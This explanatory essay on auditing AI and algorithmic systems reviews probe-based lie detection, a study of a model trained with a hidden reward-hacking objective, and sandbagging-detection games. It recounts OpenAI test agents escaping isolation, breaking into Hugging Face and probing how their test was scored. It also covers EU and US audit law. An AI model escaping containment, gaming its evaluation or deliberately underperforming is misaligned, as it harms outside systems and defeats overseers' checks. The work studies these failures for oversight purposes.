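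In this task, nothing could replace access. But the probes had no canaries, which can reveal altered answers even to an auditor with black-box access. The simulated operator was also only partly dishonest, because it substituted the input but supplied the real internal numbers for that substitute. Goyal and colleagues expect those numbers to be harder to fake than a yes/no answer, and say that an auditor would need a capable probe and many samples to detect fake numbers.

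**Lies.** The language models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive that was not shown to the probes. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' scores by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 exchanges, the probes scored 0.90 without hidden layers and 0.98 with one. With one hidden layer and only 100 exchanges, they scored 0.92, slightly better than with no hidden layers and thirty times as much data.

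The averages hide large differences between models. The probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral when given only the text of the replies. Full access raised the score by 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. For Mistral, more data could make up for missing layers. A law that based its access requirements on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access for another.

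The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as when a model denies knowing an answer because the user has announced a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, and extra access sometimes lowered the score. The probes may have learned to recognise an instruction to lie more than lying itself. An auditor who reports that a white-box lie detector found no lies should therefore say which kinds of lies it has caught before.

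### How far the experiment reaches

The classifiers in the first two tasks take five inputs and have fewer than 900 parameters each, and the largest probe was more than 200 times the size of the model it audited. A probe used to audit a large language model would be much smaller than the model. The researchers also trained their probes on more than a thousand classifiers for which they knew the right answers, whereas a real auditor typically has only one system and doesn't know the right answers for it.

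Goyal and colleagues' trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so the results look better than an auditor could count on. But she might have a better method than any of their probes. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks can't represent all audits. They also did not vary access to weights, training data or documents, which make up much of the access Casper and colleagues ask for.

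The experiment gives good reason to match an auditor's access to the claim they have to check. Data and computing power largely replaced access for questions about averages, only partly replaced it for lies, and did not replace it at all for altered answers.

### Finding a hidden objective

In a 2025 experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, auditors did differ in their access to weights and training data. Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

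The researchers first taught the model about supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also began to exploit others. In effect, it aimed for high scores from the reward models whether or not this helped the user.

Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the evidence is limited because only one team had restricted access, and it lacked both the weights and the training data. A team with only the training data could have learned a lot by searching it for documents about reward models.

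Later auditing experiments gave less consistent results. *AuditBench*, a 2026 study by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, had an AI agent audit 56 models with hidden behaviours. Some white-box tools helped the agent, but it did best with black-box tools that produced many varied prompts.

In a game that UK AISI researchers published in late 2025, some of the models deliberately did badly on certain tests. Black-box methods failed because these models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Methods that examined the models' internals seemed promising but were also unreliable. Further training on a single correct example restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which could lead to false accusations. An auditor can use this method only if the operator lets her fine-tune the model.

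### Three researchers at OpenAI

The teams in these games had terms of access designed for research. In the summer of 2026, outside investigators had to negotiate theirs with a company that had just had a serious incident. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

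OpenAI gave access to two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

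The three researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, spread over three visits. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the nature of the test contribute? (OpenAI asked for this question.)

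The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already built a message board in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents in the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. The outside researchers had no mandate to assess how OpenAI had handled these warnings.

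Before the investigation, METR had set out what a thorough inquiry into such an incident would need, as The Decoder reported. The researchers got part of it:

| What METR wanted | What the researchers got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 percent of the agents, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to recreate events | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little of the agent's activity |
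| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company. But it meant the investigators couldn't test whether the model would do the same, or something worse, in slightly different circumstances.

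### Data and computing power in practice

The investigators' experience supports Goyal and colleagues' point that access is not the only constraint. For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI provided a much broader set for the third visit, and they revised their findings substantially.

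They also checked whether this set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Any auditor who depends on an operator's selection could use a similar check. This check would not have revealed messages missing from the board's records, which also came from OpenAI.

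Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), far more than three people could read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. They used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, which also raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Sol had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Investigators with their own computing budget could have compared Sol's conclusions with those of another company's model.

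### What the investigators could publish

The researchers could freely describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. Their private report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited them to 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others. The copy on Redwood Research's website also marks a place where OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the main model.

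The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers have to take the researchers' word for this, but they don't have to rely on OpenAI's. The researchers took no payment apart from the credits. They admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

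Even on these terms, Wijk and colleagues learned things that had not been clear at first. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first notice, on 21 July, that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's August account, published after the researchers had shared their findings, also describes agents that kept attacking days after finding the right answer.

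The access was therefore enough to establish much of what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how training had produced this behaviour or whether OpenAI should have stopped it earlier.

### Secrets, privacy and theft

Companies say they limit access mainly to protect trade secrets and personal data and to prevent theft of the model.

The risk of theft is the best reason to refuse an auditor a copy of the weights, because anyone who has the file can run the model without paying for its development. It is a weaker reason to stop the auditor from examining the weights. Casper and colleagues propose remote interfaces that prevent copying, secure rooms for auditors, and legal duties like those of auditors in other industries. The visits to OpenAI showed that supervised access on site can work at short notice, at least for transcripts, which OpenAI says the researchers read unredacted.

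Black-box access carries risks too. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary queries to infer a model's characteristics, extract training data and train imitations. But if a company already sells access to the public, it protects little by refusing the same access to an auditor. The benefits office has more reason to be cautious, because an auditor who could submit unlimited claims might work out its secret rule. The office could ask her to sign a confidentiality agreement and limit the number of claims she submits.

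Supervised access can also protect personal data. The auditor could work at the office with claimants' records that have the names removed, and take away only totals. She would calculate these totals herself, whereas the journalists in Amsterdam had to trust the city's figures. Cen and Alur note that EU regulators must in any case limit their use of personal data to what is necessary and proportionate.

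None of these arrangements settles what an auditor may publish. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions in response. Vennavally-Rao's *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (2026) reports that more than 100 experts signed a public letter calling for more independent oversight. The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets.

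The worry about exposing trade secrets is legitimate, but an audit's findings can include those secrets. If an auditor writes that the benefits program adds 10 points for foreign nationality, she reveals part of the rule and the most important result of her audit. An operator with a veto could delete that sentence as a trade secret. A neutral person who has seen the full report should therefore decide such disputes. Failing that, the auditor should be free to state whether anything important is missing, as the researchers at OpenAI did.

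Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. A regulator could use both. Embedded evaluators could examine a model's internals and publish the tests that need only its outputs, and outside auditors could repeat those tests on the version customers use.

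## What the law lets regulators and auditors inspect

The researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents could see only what the company agreed to show them. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives regulators and auditors a legal right to inspect the largest online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10 percent of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of services they cover.

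### Powers under the Digital Services Act

Companies on the list must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. The DSA gives outsiders several ways to check on them, which suit different kinds of claim:

| Power | Who uses it | Claims it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit (Article 37) | An audit firm that the platform chooses and pays | The platform has the features, policies and procedures that the DSA requires |
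| Explanation of algorithms (Article 40(3)) | The Commission or a national regulator | What the system is designed to do, and how the platform tested it |
| Inspections and orders for access (Articles 69 and 72) | The Commission, with outside experts if it wants them | Which program and settings are in use, and what reasons the staff wrote down |
| Access to non-public data (Article 40(4)) | Researchers vetted by a national regulator | How the system affects groups of users on average |
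| Access to public data (Article 40(12)) | Researchers who meet certain conditions | Whether the posts and advertisements users see match the platform's reports |

An explanation is only the platform's own account, and it may be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which TikTok gave some test accounts the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed them, although the accounts had never commented on anything. That explanation was for users, but a regulator that doubts an explanation can order access to the platform's databases and algorithms and check the explanation against them. For example, it could make X hand over the ranking weights that were missing from its 2025 code.

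Bekavac and Mayer point out that the law's article on non-public data neither mentions nor excludes source code, so vetted researchers may be able to request it. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

### What the first audits checked

The audit firm's fee can't depend on the result, and the firm can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year. Solarova and colleagues studied the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared in late 2024. The auditors, EY and KPMG, followed a standard that borrows its methods from financial auditing, such as reading documents, questioning managers and repeating procedures. They checked the same three duties in very different ways:

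| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating |
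| Do not target advertisements using sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers can't select such categories | Noted that advertisers are responsible by contract for the data they use | Tested that the system blocks advertisements with banned keywords |

EY's comparison at YouTube can show that the options have some effect, but its check at Meta can't, because a button that is easy to find may still change nothing. The checks on sensitive data also don't rule out indirect targeting. An advertiser who can't select "people with diabetes" might reach many of them by selecting people interested in sugar-free recipes.

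KPMG was the most open about what it couldn't establish, and it gave TikTok worse conclusions on those points. EY published no accuracy figures for YouTube's sorting by age and still reached a positive conclusion. If this pattern continues, platforms will have a reason to hire auditors who admit less. But Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of four reports from the first year. The confidential annexes may describe better tests, and the firms may have improved their methods since.

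Auditors sometimes contradict the company that pays them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors in 2026, for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument. Whether Pornhub verified ages was easy to check, since anyone can open the site and see if it asks for proof.

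A platform's own statistics are harder to assess. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but Scott and Jahangir couldn't tell whether this was all the AI-generated content on the platform. That figure would be nearly all of such videos if there were 80 million, but only about a tenth if there were 750 million.

The Commission can also act without waiting for an auditor. On 6 November 2026 it published a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos on subjects such as sadness or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission can judge a risk assessment largely from TikTok's own documents, but proving how many teenagers the feed had made unhappy would be much harder.

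### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The DSA forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling. None of the first audits tested this by watching what a minor's account receives. Researchers from the institute in Bratislava that had compared the audit reports then did so themselves. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, describe the test:

1. They set up pairs of automated TikTok accounts in Germany. The two accounts in a pair had the same gender and interest, but one gave an age of 16 or 17 and the other an age of 20 or 21.
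2. For a day, each account searched for videos on its topic, watched them to the end, liked them and bookmarked them.
3. For ten days in December 2025, each account spent an hour a day on TikTok's main feed. It watched and liked videos on its topic and skipped the rest.
4. An AI model looked at three images from each video and decided whether it was an advertisement, and of what kind.
5. The researchers compared the share of advertisements on an account's topic with the share on that topic in the feeds of accounts of the same age group with other interests.

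The accounts received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. The DSA counts a video as an advertisement only if somebody pays the platform to promote it. Many commercial videos fall outside this definition, for example when a cosmetics company pays an influencer. The table shows both kinds:

| Interest and age | Advertisements under the DSA | Other commercial videos | Share of the other commercial videos on the account's topic | Share on that topic for similar-aged accounts with other interests |
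|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 21 | 148 | 92% | 6% |
| Beauty, 21 | 6 | 240 | 64% | 4% |
| Fitness, 17 | 0 | 45 | 89% | 5% |
| Fitness, 20 | 301 | 233 | 92% | 25% |
| Gaming, 16 | 7 | 44 | 93% | 0% |
| Gaming, 21 | 208 | 93 | 88% | 1% |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban as written, but that minors still receive closely targeted commercial content. Nearly all of that content lacked the label that TikTok's published policy requires creators to add.

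The evidence for compliance is weak. TikTok clearly showed these minors far fewer advertisements than the adults, but 28 advertisements are too few to rule out profiling. Three of the seven advertisements shown to the gaming minor were about gaming, compared with 2 of 21 for the other minors. The study marks this difference as statistically significant but also warns that the numbers are too small for a reliable conclusion. An exact test supports that warning, since a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. The study also didn't cover children who give a false age.

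The finding about other commercial videos is much stronger, though it doesn't show that TikTok singles out advertising. The accounts had liked everything on their topic, so the feed probably matched ordinary videos to their interests in the same way. The study also reports that targeting was five to eight times as strong for minors as for adults, but this compares influencer videos shown to minors with paid advertisements shown to adults. For influencer and brand videos alone, the gap between the last two columns is 84 to 93 percentage points for minors and 60 to 87 for adults.

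Each combination of age and interest had only one account. The analysis excluded a fourth pair, whose interest was politics, because the AI model often misclassified that pair's videos. In a check of 113 videos on the other topics, the model identified the kind of advertisement correctly about 90 percent of the time.

An official auditor who tested only the ban as written could have found TikTok compliant and missed all the influencer videos. Solarova and colleagues want the law to define advertising by its commercial purpose. Until legislators change the definition, a better audit would reveal the problem but would not find a violation of this rule.

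### Researchers' access and the fine on X

Outsiders can run tests like this only if they are allowed to collect data. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a platform had violated the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three violations: X's paid checkmarks deceived users, its database of advertisements was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

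X's terms of service forbade even eligible researchers to collect public posts automatically, and its application process created what the European Commission called "unnecessary barriers", according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X had published much of its recommender's code but forbade outsiders to collect the posts they would need to compare the code with its results.

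In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems with advertising data and researchers' access. X promised to process applications faster, provide the data for free and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect it themselves. An external auditor will check the changes. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that the board of national regulators had judged X's audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. In response, the Commission clarified several points that X must consider. X has six months to carry out the plan, so researchers can't yet judge whether it works. X is also challenging the fine in court, and the American government has announced that it will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

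### Who checks a high-risk system under the AI Act

The DSA doesn't cover the benefits office, but the EU AI Act may. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Someone has to check these before the system goes into use:

| Type of system | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Benefits, hiring, credit scoring, education, policing, migration and courts | The provider, meaning the company or agency that developed it |
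| Biometrics, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official technical standards, and otherwise an outside body |
| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever checks the product under existing law, often an outside body |

The vendor of the benefits program would therefore certify its own work. Self-certification is quick and cheap, and the vendor knows the system best, but it is not an external audit. The first outsider to examine the program might be an official responding to a complaint.

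The outside bodies, called notified bodies, are usually private companies that a member state has authorised. The provider chooses and pays one. A notified body can examine the training and test data and run its own tests. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking and they have proved insufficient.

National authorities can examine a high-risk system after it is on the market. They have a right to the provider's documentation and to the data used for training and testing. They can demand the source code only if they give reasons and meet two conditions:

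- They need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
- They have exhausted the tests and checks that they can base on the provider's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

This order makes sense for questions about averages but works less well for hidden exceptions, such as a line of code that sets one claim's score to zero. The vendor could argue that the program has passed every test, so the authority doesn't need the code. The authority could answer that testing is insufficient because no practical number of tests can rule out such an exception. The authority has the better argument, but a court may have to decide.

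The conditions also mention source code but not model weights. For a learned rule like Rotterdam's, an authority would need the trained model as well, and the provider might dispute whether "source code" includes it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, people affected by these systems have to rely on other laws, such as data protection and discrimination law.

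### What California makes AI developers report

The United States has no general law on auditing AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only developers of the most powerful models, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must:

- publish a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks
- publish a report on each new model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part
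- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally
- report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It therefore makes some claims checkable in principle, such as a company's claim that it follows its own framework. But it gives outsiders no routine right to enter the company and check. It also doesn't require an audit, so a developer can report that no outside evaluator took part. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

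SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. According to Goyal and colleagues, it didn't require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, because the law is limited to death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents were taking part in a test when they attacked the company. A narrow definition spares the state many trivial reports, but it should cover cases where a model under test gets out and affects outside systems.

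Goyal and colleagues also mention federal bills that would require audits of the leading AI companies. A related bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to submit to government evaluation and provide code, training data and model weights on request. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

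### Source code in trade agreements

Even a government that wants to inspect code may have promised not to demand it. Several trade agreements forbid a country to require access to the source code of software owned by someone from a partner country. Companies wanted this protection because a government could otherwise demand the code as the price of entering its market and pass it to a local competitor. The exceptions vary:

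| Agreement | What it forbids | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, among Pacific countries and the UK | Requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, selling or using the software | Covers only mass-market software, and not software for critical infrastructure |
| USMCA (United States, Mexico and Canada) | The same, and also requiring access to an algorithm expressed in the code | A regulator or court may demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
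| EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement | Requiring access to source code | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the safety of users online |

Under the USMCA, a Canadian regulator investigating complaints about an American hiring tool could demand its source code. A law requiring every foreign vendor to give its code to a private auditor before selling anything would be harder to defend, because there would be no specific investigation and the auditor is not a regulator. A law requiring vendors to publish their code would be even harder to defend. The legal scholar Kristina Irion warned in a 2021 study for German consumer organisations that trade-agreement clauses limiting demands for source code could restrict the EU's future rules on AI.

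The source-code clauses don't prevent most audit methods, such as testing the program, examining its logs and comparing outcomes for different groups. Model weights are arguably not source code, though a vendor might call them an algorithm expressed in source code. The digital trade chapters of the CPTPP and USMCA exclude government procurement, so a benefits office can demand the code in its contract when it buys the program. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting a source-code clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that it wanted room to regulate technology at home.

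### More access

Legislators have responded to the limits of verification in three main ways. One is to give auditors and regulators more access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does. This works for systems already in use and lets inspectors follow up anything that looks suspicious. It can also reduce the operator's control over the evidence, which mattered in the investigation at OpenAI.

A right of access is useful only to someone with the time and skill to use it. New York City's regulator missed most of the potential violations that the state's reviewers found at the same companies. Auditors also can't inspect records that nobody kept. Making extra copies of a model or a claimant's file for them to inspect also increases the risk of theft.

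### Evidence prepared in advance

Legislators can require operators to create evidence before anyone complains. The AI Act's logging duties are a modest example. A stricter law could also require cryptographic commitments to each version of a program and receipts for claimants. Such evidence protects secrets better than disclosure does, and nobody can create it afterwards.

Legislators who require logging have to guess which evidence people will need, so logs that satisfy the AI Act may still lack the inputs needed to replay a decision. Operators also write these records themselves, so someone has to check them against outside sources. Because logging requirements burden every operator, including a small charity whose program only sorts its mail, it is reasonable to set the strictest requirements for systems whose mistakes do the most damage.

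### Making the operator prove its case

A legislator can also decide who loses when there isn't enough evidence to settle a dispute. Suppose 100 people claim that the benefits office treated them unlawfully. The evidence shows that 25 are right and 35 are wrong, but is inconclusive for the other 40. The office wins those 40 disputes if claimants have to prove their case, and loses them if it has to prove that it acted lawfully.

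Shifting the burden of proof to the office gives it a strong reason to keep good records, without legislators having to specify which ones. It is also fairer where only the operator has the evidence. In the Horizon cases, the English courts' presumption that computers work correctly put the burden on the sub-postmasters instead.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive only covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so someone who wrongly lost three months of benefits would usually get no compensation under it. The Commission withdrew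 a separate proposal on AI liability that would have eased the burden of proof in other cases.

The main objection to shifting the burden of proof to operators is that some can't prove their case even if they did nothing wrong. Nobody can prove that a DNA program's likelihood ratio is the true one, or that a programmer had no bad motive. An operator facing this burden may abandon a useful system, or replace it with clerks whose reasons are even harder to check. Liability also helps only people who know that software harmed them and can afford to sue. Shifting only part of the burden avoids some of these problems. For example, the law could require the operator to prove which rule and data it used, since it can record both, and require the claimant to prove that the rule was unlawful.

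### What a passed audit is worth

Audits can also do harm if people trust them too much. Suppose 20 of 100 platforms violate a rule, and an audit catches 30 percent of the violators with no false positives. It fails 6 platforms and passes 94, of which 14 are violators. A platform that passes still has about a 15 percent chance of violating the rule (14 / 94), compared with 20 percent before the audit. If the regulator then stops watching the platforms that passed, users may be worse off than with no audit.

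TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the quality system of the French breast implant manufacturer PIP. In 2010 French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or examine the manufacturer's business records, although it had to act on signs of a violation. Patients who trusted the certificate probably assumed that someone had checked what was in the implants. The EU has since required unannounced visits to manufacturers of medical devices.

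Operators can also misuse a passed audit, for example by citing it in court as proof that they took enough care. One remedy is to require auditors to report which claims they tested, how they tested them, and what their tests would have missed. Legislators can also specify that passing an audit doesn't protect an operator from liability. This removes one reason to buy the most lenient audit, but it also makes audits less attractive to honest companies, so legislators who want audits to happen will usually have to make them compulsory.
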